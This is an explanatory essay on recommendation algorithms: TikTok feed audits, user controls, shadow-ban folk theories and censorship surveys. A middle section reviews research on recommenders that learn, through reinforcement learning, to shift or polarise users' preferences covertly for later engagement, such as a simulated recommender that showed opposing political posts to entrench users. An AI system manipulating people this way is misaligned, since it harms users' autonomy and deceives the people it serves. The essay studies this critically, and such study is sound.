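Kaplan and colleagues' accounts saw a few hundred videos each. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran most of their 68 accounts for up to an hour a day over 15 days, to measure gradual changes in the feed's makeup. The accounts used TikTok's website from US locations. Each had an interest in US politics, vaccines, climate change or the flat-earth theory, and usually took one side. A language model checked whether each video matched the account's topic and side, and the account watched, liked and bookmarked those that did. Most accounts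 also did this for any cooking video, as cooking was the neutral topic.

The researchers trained 32 accounts on both cooking and a divisive topic, using the same number of videos for each. Videos matching these interests soon filled about 70 percent of the feeds, but almost all of them were about cooking. A second round of training on the divisive topic after three days hardly changed this.

Another 32 accounts, eight for each topic, trained only on their divisive topic. Over the 15 days, the eight climate accounts saw a total of 6 videos about climate change. The vaccine accounts saw 126 videos on their topic, the flat-earth accounts 735, and the politics accounts 5,117. Cooking eventually dominated the climate, vaccine and flat-earth feeds, even though none of these accounts had trained on it. In the politics feeds, cooking settled at around a quarter, and politics made up most of the rest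 from the second day on.

The feeds converged in two quite different ways. One set settled on a large, stable share of politics, while the others drifted from the account's original subject towards recipes. The second result should surprise anyone who expects engagement ranking always to favour the most divisive material.

Pecher and colleagues see signs that TikTok suppresses topics associated with misinformation. They argue that popularity can't fully explain the decline in vaccine videos, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics have similar numbers of uses. The script the accounts followed may explain part of the decline. The accounts accepted every cooking video but skipped videos that opposed their position on their own topic, so an anti-vaccine account would have skipped many of the vaccine videos it saw. But the politics accounts followed the same rule and their feeds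 stayed political, so the script alone can't explain the difference between topics.

A feedback loop could still explain much of why the feeds filled with recipes. Cooking videos turn up in almost any feed, and each one gave the system another positive example to learn from, while climate videos appeared too rarely to provide as many. But a policy term that lowered the scores of videos about vaccines and climate change would also have left the feeds full of recipes.

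### Three French accounts and the sad feed

Amnesty International's *Dragged into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a test closer to the sad feed. In July and August 2025, a researcher ran three accounts in France with a listed age of 13. They played every video about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else.

All three accounts received sad videos in the first five minutes, before the researcher had shown any preference. Within 20 minutes, nearly every video was about mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Within three hours of viewing, all three feeds included videos expressing suicidal thoughts. TikTok has told regulators that it works to prevent concentrations of sad content, but Amnesty found no sign of this in the three feeds.

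Three accounts are far too few to show how often this happens to teenagers. The routine was also extreme, since few people replay every sad video and reject everything else. The test does show that a feed can go this far within an evening's use, even in a country where EU law requires TikTok to reduce such risks.

For a more controlled test, Amnesty worked with two of the Northeastern researchers, who copied parts of one account's history to new accounts. When watched sad videos made up 4.9 percent of the copied history, almost 13 percent of the next recommendations were sad videos. At 7.6 percent, the figure was 16 percent. Amnesty presents this as the system multiplying sad content, but the history percentages include videos the account skipped. Because the researcher had played the sad videos twice, their share of the viewing time was much larger. Any recommender that learns from watching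 would raise the share of any topic watched this way. The test also used only 12 accounts, a sample Amnesty itself calls relatively small.

### What real viewing histories contain

Test accounts simulate one or two interests that never fade. To study real users' feeds, researchers ask volunteers to download and donate their TikTok viewing histories. These histories record what the feed showed each person, but not what it would have shown had that person acted differently.

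Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, looked at 1,000 videos from each of 220 users. They counted a video as personalised if it shared a hashtag or creator with certain things the person had already watched, liked or saved, or was linked to an account the person followed. Slightly more than half of the videos qualified. But about 20 percent qualified even after the researchers shuffled videos between users, so some matches were coincidences. They estimate that TikTok was following users' known interests in 30 to 50 percent of the videos.

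Vombatkere and colleagues also compared the quarter of users with the most personalised feeds to the quarter with the least. The first group liked 14 percent of their videos and the second 3 percent. Videos from followed accounts made up 30 percent of the first group's feeds and 2 percent of the second's. They conclude that likes and follows are the main drivers of personalisation. This conclusion is partly circular, because their definition of a personalised video uses likes and follows. People who like a lot of videos would tend to get a high personalisation score even if TikTok ignored their likes.

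The two groups skipped videos at nearly the same rate. In an interview with the University of Washington (2024), one of the researchers said that scrolling past a video faster doesn't seem to affect the algorithm as much. The cloning study, in which skipping cut the topic by nearly half, measured something different, so the findings don't necessarily conflict. Vombatkere and colleagues counted how often people skipped videos of any kind, which is little evidence of whether someone who skips cooking videos will see fewer of them.

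The importance of each signal may also change over time. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) repeated earlier tests after about three years and found that watching now had the strongest effect, whereas one of the original studies had found that follows did. The two results aren't fully comparable, because records the team requested from TikTok suggested that the system had disregarded some of their accounts' likes and follows. The team also got quite different results when they changed the measure or slightly altered the accounts' interests. They conclude that findings from such audits often hold only for a short time, and the figures from the cloning study may become outdated just as quickly.

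*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that narrowness doesn't last. The researchers used software to sort millions of videos from 100 donated histories into 100 groups by their sound and images. On an average day, people's feeds contained videos from around 52 groups, but they spent about half their viewing time on five. About four of those five groups changed from one day to the next, and over six months, a person's top five groups took up only about 22 percent of viewing time. Masood and colleagues describe this as a series of small, short-lived bubbles within varied viewing.

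That is reassuring about feeds in general, but less so about the sad feed. Many of the groups reflect a format more than a theme, such as people talking into microphones. A run of sad videos could include someone speaking to the camera, a slideshow with sad lyrics and a scene from a film, which the software might put in three different groups. A relentlessly sad feed could therefore still look varied by this measure. An average over 100 people could also hide a few who are stuck in narrow feeds.

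### Which topics linger

The Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer sorted videos by theme instead, using keywords in their transcripts and on-screen text. For every video on a topic, the Post counted the videos on the same topic among the previous 50 and among the next 50. It then averaged the change separately for videos people watched almost to the end and videos they skipped. The Post compared these two effects to get its figures of 2.2 skips for mental health and 1.3 for cats.

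Suppose a viewer either watches or skips each video, and the effects add up. The share of mental health videos then holds steady if the viewer skips 2.2 for every one watched, which means watching about 31 percent of them. For cat videos, the break-even point is about 43 percent. Someone who watches 40 percent of both kinds would therefore see more mental health videos and fewer cat videos. Amy Russell, a 35-year-old user whose feed was about one-eleventh mental health videos, told the Post that the cat videos she wanted "disappear really quickly".

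This explains how a topic can feel hard to get rid of to someone who mostly skips it, but not why the figures differ between topics. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that mental health may be a topic people want only sometimes. If so, their skips wouldn't reliably show whether they had lost interest, and a system trained on their behaviour could learn to give those skips less weight.

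The analysis also can't separate the effect of watching a video from the effect of the viewer's mood. A person who finishes one video about anxiety is likely to finish the next one too, which would raise the number of anxiety videos that follow even if the first video had no effect. The cloning method avoids this problem, but Kaplan and colleagues didn't test mental health videos.

### Why a rejected topic comes back

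Ordinary learning from behaviour can keep bringing back a topic that a user has rejected, because old signals keep some of their weight and a returning user supplies new ones. The topic's return is therefore not proof that the platform is deliberately promoting it.

Suppose a system estimates a viewer's interest in cooking as the share of cooking videos they watched rather than skipped. The viewer watches 90, loses interest, and skips the next 60. If the system counts the whole history, it still estimates their interest at 90/150, or 60 percent.

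A system with a shorter memory has the opposite weakness, because it soon drops the viewer's skips from its count. If it counts only the last 60 cooking videos, its estimate falls to zero after 60 skips. But if cooking later turns up by chance and the viewer watches 20 videos, the last 60 consist of 40 skips and 20 views, and the estimate rises to 33 percent. With a longer memory, cooking comes back because the system still counts the old views. In both cases it comes back even though nobody at the platform wants to promote it.

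The second half of that example resembles the return test, in which the accounts had gone back to watching. On the evidence the system has, a person who plays cooking videos to the end has probably changed their mind, and ignoring this would be a different fault. But someone trying to quit betting would want the system to ignore their full views. A few full views aren't enough for the system to distinguish these two cases.

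Real users may also be able to displace a topic more easily than the test accounts did. Kaplan and colleagues' scripts rejected one subject without selecting another, whereas a person who finds something better to watch gives the system a positive signal about what to recommend instead.

### Control as a design choice

A platform can let a user's refusal override its model's guesses instead of treating it as one more piece of evidence. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind an Instagram page where users can read and edit a list of their inferred interests. Meta, which owns Instagram, stores each removal separately from the model's guesses and gives it priority until the user changes it, so later viewing can't undo it.

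Users can still see content about an interest after removing it. In a randomised trial, Meta demoted content that merely resembled a removed interest, and same-day reappearances fell by 11.8 percent compared with its existing filter, but some still got through. Deciding what counts as a cooking video, for example, is hard, and a filter that is too broad would remove things the user still wants.

The same paper shows why an explicit control is useful. When 393 users reviewed the interests Meta displayed to them, they rated about 88 percent as accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41 percent reflected content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29 percent were passing interests. More viewing would not have corrected the first kind of mistake, because the system had inferred those interests from what users viewed.

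Meta's figures also suggest a commercial reason to keep such controls weak. Videos that matched an interest the user had asked for had a higher like rate than other recommendations (11.6 percent compared with 9.9 percent), but people spent 10 percent less time on each. The comparison was not randomised, so the difference may have other causes. But if showing people what they requested does reduce viewing time, a platform that cared only about viewing time would lose some by doing it.

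Critics of TikTok therefore have a reasonable argument that doesn't depend on how the algorithm learns. TikTok chose to make users hold down on a video or open the Share menu to reach "not interested", which Kaplan and colleagues call unintuitive. Piotr Sapiezynski, one of the researchers, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what it promises is a "dark pattern", a design that misleads users, and that it violates the EU's Digital Services Act.

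The argument about where TikTok puts the button is stronger than the one about what the button promises users. In the experiment, the button usually worked for as long as the accounts kept using it, and it is debatable whether TikTok promises anything to a user who later returns to the topic. TikTok clearly chose the button's placement, but that placement is the same for cooking and betting videos, so it isn't evidence that TikTok favours either. If staff knew that few people find the button and that some feeds stay narrow as a result, TikTok would be knowingly leaving the narrowing in place.

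The placement of the "not interested" button matters because the button worked better than swiping. The topic came back in 5 of 15 runs after "not interested", compared with 11 of 15 after swiping. A script never has to look for the button, but a user who doesn't know it exists can only swipe.

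## Can an algorithm learn to steer people without being told to?

A system that ranks by the next click gains nothing by showing sad videos to someone who prefers cat videos, but one trained to increase engagement over weeks or months might gain if the sad videos changed the viewer in a way that made them engage more later.

Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training on long-run results. The system takes a series of actions, receives numerical rewards along the way, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to raise the total reward. Researchers call a system myopic if its training counts only the immediate response.

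Suppose a viewer engages with 50 percent of cat videos but only 30 percent of the first ten sad videos, then acquires a taste for sad videos and engages with 70 percent of the rest. Over 30 videos, a feed of cats gets 15 engagements and a feed of sad videos gets 3 + 14 = 17. A myopic system that knows the current rates shows cats throughout. A system trained on total engagements can learn to show sad videos, changing the viewer's taste in the process. The cat feed is ahead until the 20th video, when the totals are equal, so the sad feed does better only over a longer period.

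### Incentives that a training method can hide

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive to change users present if doing so would raise the score, revealed if the training method lets a capable learner pick up on it, and pursued if the learner acts on it. Myopic training, which gives the learner no credit for later benefits, is supposed to keep the incentive hidden.

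The researchers tested whether the incentive to steer stays hidden when another process selects among learners. In population-based training, many learners train side by side, and copies of the best fifth periodically replace the worst fifth. In one test, each learner played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting added half a point to the current round's score but took a full point off the next, so a learner that always defected averaged −0.5 a round and one that always cooperated averaged 0. Learners trained only on the current round defected, as intended. When the researchers added population-based training with large populations, the learners often cooperated, although each was still trained only on the current round. The selection step had favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier moves.

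Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site where seeing an article raised a reader's interest in similar ones, and where readers visited more or less often depending on how well the top article suited them. Population-based training made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster, and interests changed more overall. Among learners of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60 percent accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the incentive. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the result shows only that the selection step in population-based training increased it.

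They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner would benefit from the changes it had made. This worked well in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Polarising users to win clicks later

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a simulation that is closer to the example of the acquired taste. A recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and received a reward for every click. It could not observe users' opinions directly and had only counts of what it had shown and what they had clicked. One user began by clicking on 40 percent of left-wing posts and 10 percent of the others. The researchers assumed that posts from the opposing side make people more attached to their own, and they capped the chance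 of a click at 75 percent.

The recommender learned a policy with three stages. With left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing posts, even though the expected clicks on each were initially about 0.3 lower than on a left-wing post. In the second half it returned to left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. Centrists, whose opinions the recommender couldn't usefully shift, mostly got what they already liked.

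Kasirzadeh and Evans base the rule that opposing posts polarise users on research about real social media users, but they call their version greatly simplified. If opposing posts made people more moderate instead, trying to polarise users this way would fail.

The tactic also collected only about as many clicks as a crude alternative that recommended ten posts at random and then stayed with the source that had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because repeated training runs arrived at the manipulative policy when a safer one would have done about as well. It is also mildly encouraging, since a platform in this position could give up the tactic and lose few clicks. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the random phase would also have included some polarising posts.

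### Penalising changes in taste

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, asked whether a platform could predict how its recommendations would change users' preferences and train against those changes. They simulated users whose preferences moved over ten rounds of recommendations. Users with certain preferences chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those preferences.

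The researchers rewarded the penalised version of the recommender for engagement and for how well its recommendations suited both the user's initial preferences and the preferences the user would have developed under random recommendations. They used random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

| Value of the items chosen, judged by | Myopic | Long-run | Long-run, penalised |
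|---|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences users started with. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but not as far.

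The penalised system's three scores add up to 16.05, compared with 6.33 for the unpenalised one. Training had maximised exactly this total, which makes the difference less impressive. Engagement fell by 30 percent, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but that few platforms would accept.

A real platform can't read its users' preferences, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from records of what users saw and chose. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised systems correctly, but it estimated the unpenalised system's total at 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. A safety check based on these estimates would therefore have understated the problem. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, so their results don't indicate how common such settings are.

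### Does the algorithm intend it?

No person chose the outcome in these simulations, so it wasn't deliberate steering. Whether the algorithm could have intended it depends on how intent is defined. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A recommender trained on engagement meets some of these criteria more clearly than others.

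A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. A recommender trained on long-term reward has this incentive whenever it can change users' tastes in ways that increase that reward. A myopic recommender, trained only on immediate reward, can gain from provoking a reaction now, such as with an infuriating headline, but its training doesn't reward it for changes in taste that only increase engagement next month.

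Carroll, Chan and colleagues say a system has intent if it "can be understood as engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects an objective. This definition doesn't require consciousness, but it is meant to exclude accidents, such as a polarising post that comes up during random exploration. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender fits the definition fairly well, because it used the tactic on users it could shift and not on centrists. A next-click ranker doesn't fit if it would have shown the same video whether or not the video changed the viewer. For many real systems, it is unclear whether they have intent, because they have no explicit model of the world that an auditor could inspect.

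**Covertness** is the extent to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Most feeds are probably covert in this sense. Users may know that a feed is personalised without knowing that training rewarded the system for a video's effect on their later visits, and the platform's engineers may not know what the system has learned.

**Harm** is the hardest condition to judge, because it requires a view of how the person would otherwise have changed. Using their initial preferences as the baseline treats all learning as suspect, while using a random feed assumes that random content is harmless. Some influence is also welcome. A program that chooses maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe about maths.

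The definition of intent has legal consequences. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies it to the phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques" in the EU's AI legislation, and argues that purpose doesn't require human-like reasoning. On that reading, a systematic pattern an algorithm had learned could qualify even if no employee wanted it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible either way.

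A system can also do harm without meeting the test for intent. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements, so systems trained to predict behaviour come to favour content that provokes such reactions. This requires no plan to change anyone, and it could happen in a system that optimises only for the next click.

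### What is known about real platforms

Some recommender systems are already trained to pursue long-run goals. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a reinforcement learning system that the Chinese video app Kuaishou has fully launched. Its training rewards it for shortening the time until users return. After about 100 days of a live trial, its users opened the app 0.45 percent more often than users of the method it replaced.

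This system chooses videos indirectly, by setting the weights on eight predictions, such as viewing time, likes and comments. It can change the weights with every request. They can decide whether a sad video ranks above a cat video, so the system has some means of steering people. But Cai and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone's tastes changed.

In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), Pinterest employees describe a method that brings long-run goals into ordinary ranking models as well. It gives a recommendation credit for what the user does later in the session, including in what they call a "rabbit hole" of related images. Pinterest uses it for its home feed, related images, search and notifications. The method also penalises images that users open and abandon within a second, so pursuing long-run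 goals can discourage clickbait. Wang and colleagues report gains in engagement and retention, which could come from better recommendations, changes in users' tastes or both.

The term "reinforcement learning" isn't by itself evidence that a system has a long-run goal. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) notes that some deployed systems described this way, including Kuaishou's OneRec, learn to agree with an existing ranking model. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports that under OneRec's successor, interactions such as likes and comments rose by 9.6 to 29.2 percent. Views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7 percent in Kuaishou's main app and 36.7 percent in its Lite version. New videos therefore had less opportunity to be seen, but ordinary convergence could explain this, since a system that relies on past engagement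 has little data about them.

When a recommender system discovers a taste users already had, it can easily be mistaken for steering them. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a field experiment in which a short-video platform boosted videos of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent, and overall use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended. The researchers think many users already liked celebrity content, which the system had rarely shown them, and that it learned this from their responses to the boost. From outside, the platform would appear to have created that taste.

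There is therefore very little evidence that deployed recommenders have learned to change people's preferences for the sake of later gain. The 2025 and 2026 accounts from platforms show that the incentive may exist, but none shows that a system has acted on it. In 2023, the best example Carroll, Chan and colleagues could offer was the spread of clickbait and angry posts, which they call "some evidence" of learned manipulation but which may have other causes.

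The incentive to steer users may also be hard to act on in real systems. Cai and colleagues explain that a user's return comes hours or days after the recommendations that might have caused it, and that weekends and news events also affect it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who resist by clicking less whenever their opinions have drifted too far, which would reduce what an algorithm gains by steering them. But the lack of evidence for such steering is only weakly reassuring, because outsiders can't run the necessary tests and platforms have little reason to publish an embarrassing result.

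### How learned steering would differ from convergence

The most telling sign would be a series of recommendations that lower engagement now and raise it later. Except when exploring, a next-click ranker would not show a video that it predicts will do badly. In the acquired-taste example, it would never show the ten sad videos that had to come first.

Exploration also reduces engagement, but it should taper off once the system has learned how a user reacts. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender showed most of its opposing posts after it had already identified the user's side. A system that optimizes for the long run may also have a good reason to give up clicks, such as keeping users whom clickbait would drive away. A short-term loss of engagement is therefore evidence of learned steering only if the later gain comes from a change in the user's preferences.

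Researchers could detect such a change by giving everyone the same choices. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, suggests comparing people's behaviour in a fixed setting under the system and under a baseline. For example, a platform could randomly assign users to two recommenders for three months and then offer everyone the same 20 videos. If the groups chose differently, the recommenders had affected their tastes and not just their feeds. But ordinary convergence can also change tastes, so this test wouldn't show why the system made its recommendations.

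Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, a system exploits user tampering if it sometimes recommends something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. A platform can train on such a world only in simulation, but it can vary how much weight training gives to later outcomes. Cai and colleagues did this in a simulator. Simulated users returned after an average of 2.00 days with a version trained only on their next return, and after 1.96 days with one that also counted later returns. The paper did not report whether the two versions showed users different kinds of videos.

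## Why do users take a narrow feed for a deliberate one?

A platform can run experiments on its recommender, but a user has only one feed and perhaps a friend's phone to compare it with. People use this evidence to form what researchers call folk theories, informal explanations of how an algorithm works and what its makers want from it. The name refers to how people arrive at these theories, by noticing what appears, trading stories and guessing at a rule, and doesn't imply that they are wrong.

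Users cannot suspect a feed until they know that something selects its posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that 25 did not know that Facebook left anything out. They blamed missed posts on scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. The researchers then showed each participant everything their friends had posted, alongside the posts Facebook had displayed. Seven people discovered that friends they had thought silent had been posting. One had drawn a conclusion about a friendship: "I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to that person."

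Before they knew their feed was filtered, some of these users had already thought that what it showed was deliberate, and had attributed the intention to their friends. Once they saw the two columns, they blamed Facebook instead. One participant said it felt as if "someone was deciding what I wanted to see". This was closer to the truth, since people at Facebook had decided to filter the feed. But a model ranked the individual posts, and presumably nobody at the company had considered whether a particular user should see a particular friend's posts.

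Most of the 15 people who already knew about the filter had worked it out themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven had reasoned that there was too much material to show it all. Everyone who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, because Facebook gives page managers figures on how many people each post reaches. These figures show that some posts reach more people than others, but not why, so users can come up with many theories. *First I 'like' it, then I hide it* (2016), by much the same team, describes ten such theories drawn from interviews with 40 Facebook users.

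Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States. The participants believed that the algorithm held back posts connected with certain races, body types, disabilities, social classes, LGBTQ identities and political groups, a belief the researchers call the Identity Strainer Theory. Fifteen interviews can show how people reason, but not how common that reasoning is or whether TikTok holds back these posts.

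The belief could be right in two ways. TikTok might penalise such posts through a policy term. Or most viewers might engage with them slightly less, and a system that learned from those viewers would show the posts to fewer people. The second explanation requires no decision about anyone's identity, but the people affected lose audience either way. The word "suppress" covers both cases, so a user who correctly notices the loss can still be mistaken about its cause.

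Users' existing opinions of a company help them choose between explanations for a narrow feed. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) proposes using "perceived platform spirit", roughly what a user thinks the platform stands for, to examine and classify the elements of folk theories. A disruption at TikTok in January 2026 drew a strong reaction because many users were already wary of what its new ownership would do to the app, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported.

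Users sometimes see a narrow feed as a reflection of themselves rather than of the company's motives. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) describe how people can recognise parts of themselves in what TikTok's algorithm shows them. A viewer who thinks this way could conclude from a sad feed that they are sad, but that conclusion is also doubtful if the loop began when they accidentally paused on a few videos.

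### How people test for a shadow ban

Among people who post, the suspicion is often of a shadow ban, in which the platform reduces the reach of an account or post without telling its author. *Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022) summarises a survey of more than a thousand US social media users by the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology. Nearly one in ten believed they had been shadow banned, and these users most often blamed their political views (39 percent) or their beliefs on social issues (29 percent). MediaPost's *Almost 10% Of Social Media Users Suspect They Were Shadowbanned* reports that 8.1 percent of Facebook users believed this, compared with 3.2 percent of TikTok users.

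*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites the survey's figures on how people reached this conclusion. The most common sign was a fall in engagement (44 percent), followed by a check from a second account (42 percent). Respondents could give up to two answers, so some may have relied on both.

A fall in engagement is weak evidence of deliberate steering because views vary so much by chance. Suppose each video a creator posts has a 10 percent chance of reaching a large audience, and nothing about the creator or the platform changes. The chance that the next 20 videos all miss is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent. Someone who posts 200 videos in a year has about a 96 percent chance of having 20 misses in a row. Comparing new videos with the last success is even more misleading, because the video after a success will miss nine times out of ten.

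Audiences also lose interest. If viewers have started to tire of a cooking channel, they engage a little less with each new video, so the system predicts less engagement and shows the next one to fewer people. A small change in taste can therefore cause a large fall in reach. The creator might believe that someone decided to cut the video's audience, when the algorithm did so without anyone making that decision. Ibrahim and Girmay point out that view counts reflect both the system's choices and the audience's behaviour, and that separating the two would require the platform's own logs.

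The second account's feed is personalised too, which is a different problem. A friend who never watches cooking videos may see none of the creator's posts, and a new account has no history for the system to work from. Ranking leaves most posts out of most feeds, so a post's absence from any one feed is normal. Kaplan and colleagues had to give their TikTok accounts the same history before they could draw much from a difference between feeds.

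The check is more informative on a page that the platform doesn't personalise. If an author can see a post on their own profile but other people can't, low engagement is an unlikely explanation, but a technical fault is possible. When Twitter's search box stopped suggesting the names of several prominent Republicans, the company blamed a bug that it said had affected hundreds of thousands of accounts across the political spectrum.

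Even a check that rarely misses a shadow ban can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has secretly restricted 20 of 1,000 accounts. In a given month, engagement falls clearly for 18 of those 20 and, for ordinary reasons, for 30 percent of the other 980. Only 18 of the 312 accounts with a fall, or about 6 percent, are restricted. Nobody outside the platforms knows the true numbers, but shadow bans would have to be common before a fall in engagement became good evidence of one.

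Some users pool their checks. The University of Michigan's *Shadowbanning* describes this as "collaborative algorithm investigation", in which people test one another's suspicions and report back. If ten people can't find a profile, that is better evidence that it is hidden than if only one can't. Pooling is less useful for falls in engagement, because the people who join such a group are likely to be those whose views have fallen. Other beliefs spread untested. In *The shadow banning controversy*, Savolainen (2022) calls these "algorithmic folklore", which people pass on informally and can conflict with official accounts.

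The wording of the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Social Media Shadowbanning Survey* (2022) blurs the line between a ban and ordinary ranking. The survey counted people as shadow banned if they knew or suspected that the platform was blocking their posts from public view or from other users' feeds. Someone whose friends never see their posts could honestly say yes on any platform with a ranked feed. A later question asked who had "discovered and flagged" the content. The choices included a platform employee, an algorithm and another user, but there was no option for content that nobody had flagged.

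### Why a motive comes to mind

Several findings in psychology suggest that people would see a plan behind a narrow feed. These findings all come from research on other subjects, and the evidence from feeds is indirect.

People readily see motives in anything that moves or reacts as if it had goals. In 1944 Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short film of moving triangles and a circle, and nearly all of them described the shapes as characters with intentions. A feed gives similar cues when it changes after the user acts, and it may bring back a topic the user has refused, which would seem stubborn in a person. The closest evidence from feeds is the Facebook study, in which people attributed missing posts to their friends' decisions. But that study recorded what people concluded, and had no comparison that could show whether a general tendency to see agency led them to it.

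People also tend to remember the coincidences that fit a theory and forget the occasions when nothing happened. Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported in 1996 that arthritis patients believed their pain followed the weather, although records kept for more than a year showed almost no connection. At the 20 percent rate of accidental matches in Vombatkere and colleagues' shuffling test, someone who scrolls through 200 videos would see around 40 coincidences, and remembering two or three may be enough to make the feed seem uncanny. Selective memory is therefore a plausible explanation, but the shuffling test didn't measure what anyone remembered.

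The hostile media effect is the tendency of people on opposing sides to see the same coverage as biased against them. In a 1985 study, Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports favoured the other side. The finding doesn't transfer easily to recommender systems, because two users with opposing views usually see different feeds, and either could be right that their own is biased. A proper test would have to show both users the same feed.

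### How many people suspect censorship

In February 2024, Pew Research Center (2024) surveyed 10,133 US adults and found that 83 percent thought it very or somewhat likely that social media sites "intentionally censor political viewpoints that they find objectionable". In Pew's earlier surveys, the share was 72 percent in 2018, 73 percent in 2020 and 77 percent in 2022.

More Republicans than Democrats suspected censorship (93 percent to 74 percent), and the gap was wider in the share who called it very likely (66 percent to 25 percent). But most of the recent growth came from Democrats. Axios' *Most Americans think social media platforms censor political viewpoints* (2020) put the 2020 figures at 90 and 59 percent. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in late 2022 may have contributed to the later part of that rise.

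Under the hostile media effect, each party should see major technology companies as favouring the other. That fits Republicans, 71 percent of whom said the companies support liberal views over conservative ones. But only 25 percent of Democrats said the companies favour conservatives, while half said they support both equally and 22 percent said they favour liberals. The two parties may also be responding to real differences in how the companies have treated them, which an opinion survey can't rule out.

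Pew's question covers the removal of posts as well as their ranking, so the 83 percent figure doesn't measure how many people distrust their own feeds. Someone who had only read about a banned politician could reasonably answer "very likely". Far fewer people, nearly one in ten in Nicholas's survey, believed that a platform had secretly hidden their own posts.

### When the suspicion is reasonable

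Platforms do reduce the reach of posts they permit. Gillespie (2022) notes in *Do Not Recommend* that YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged this most clearly, in what they call "borderline content" policies, and finds the critics' terms "shadowbanning" and "suppression" more compelling. Ungless, Markl and Ross point out in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* that journalists have also revealed biases in both automated and human moderation, and internal documents have confirmed some users' suspicions.

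A company's denial of shadow banning can be true by its own definition and still mislead users who mean something broader. Nicholas found that Reddit and Twitter had both defined shadow banning as making a user's posts invisible to everyone else, which platforms probably do rarely. Users also use the term for having their posts ranked lower or kept out of hashtag pages. Nicholas's *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* describes a patent granted to Facebook (now Meta) in 2015 for showing a blocked comment to its author so that the author wouldn't notice the block. Meta replied that its patents don't necessarily cover the technology it uses.

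Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, calls one result of this secrecy "black box gaslighting". Platforms know far more about their algorithms than anyone else, and according to Cotter they can use the authority this gives them to make users doubt what they have observed and to discredit sound criticism. Cotter draws on interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and on online discussions. Influencers have money at stake and can misread a fall in views, but Cotter's point holds even if many of them were wrong. If the platform in the example of 1,000 accounts told all 312 worried users that it had done nothing, it would be right about 294 and wrong about 18, and none of them could find out which group they were in.

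Secrecy has legitimate uses. Nicholas gives the example of a troll who tries every misspelling of a slur and would learn from block notices which ones the filter catches. But this example justifies secrecy only towards people trying to get around the rules. Nicholas recommends that platforms limit shadow bans to such users, disclose when they use them, and give selected outside researchers data on the content affected.

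### How users act on their theories

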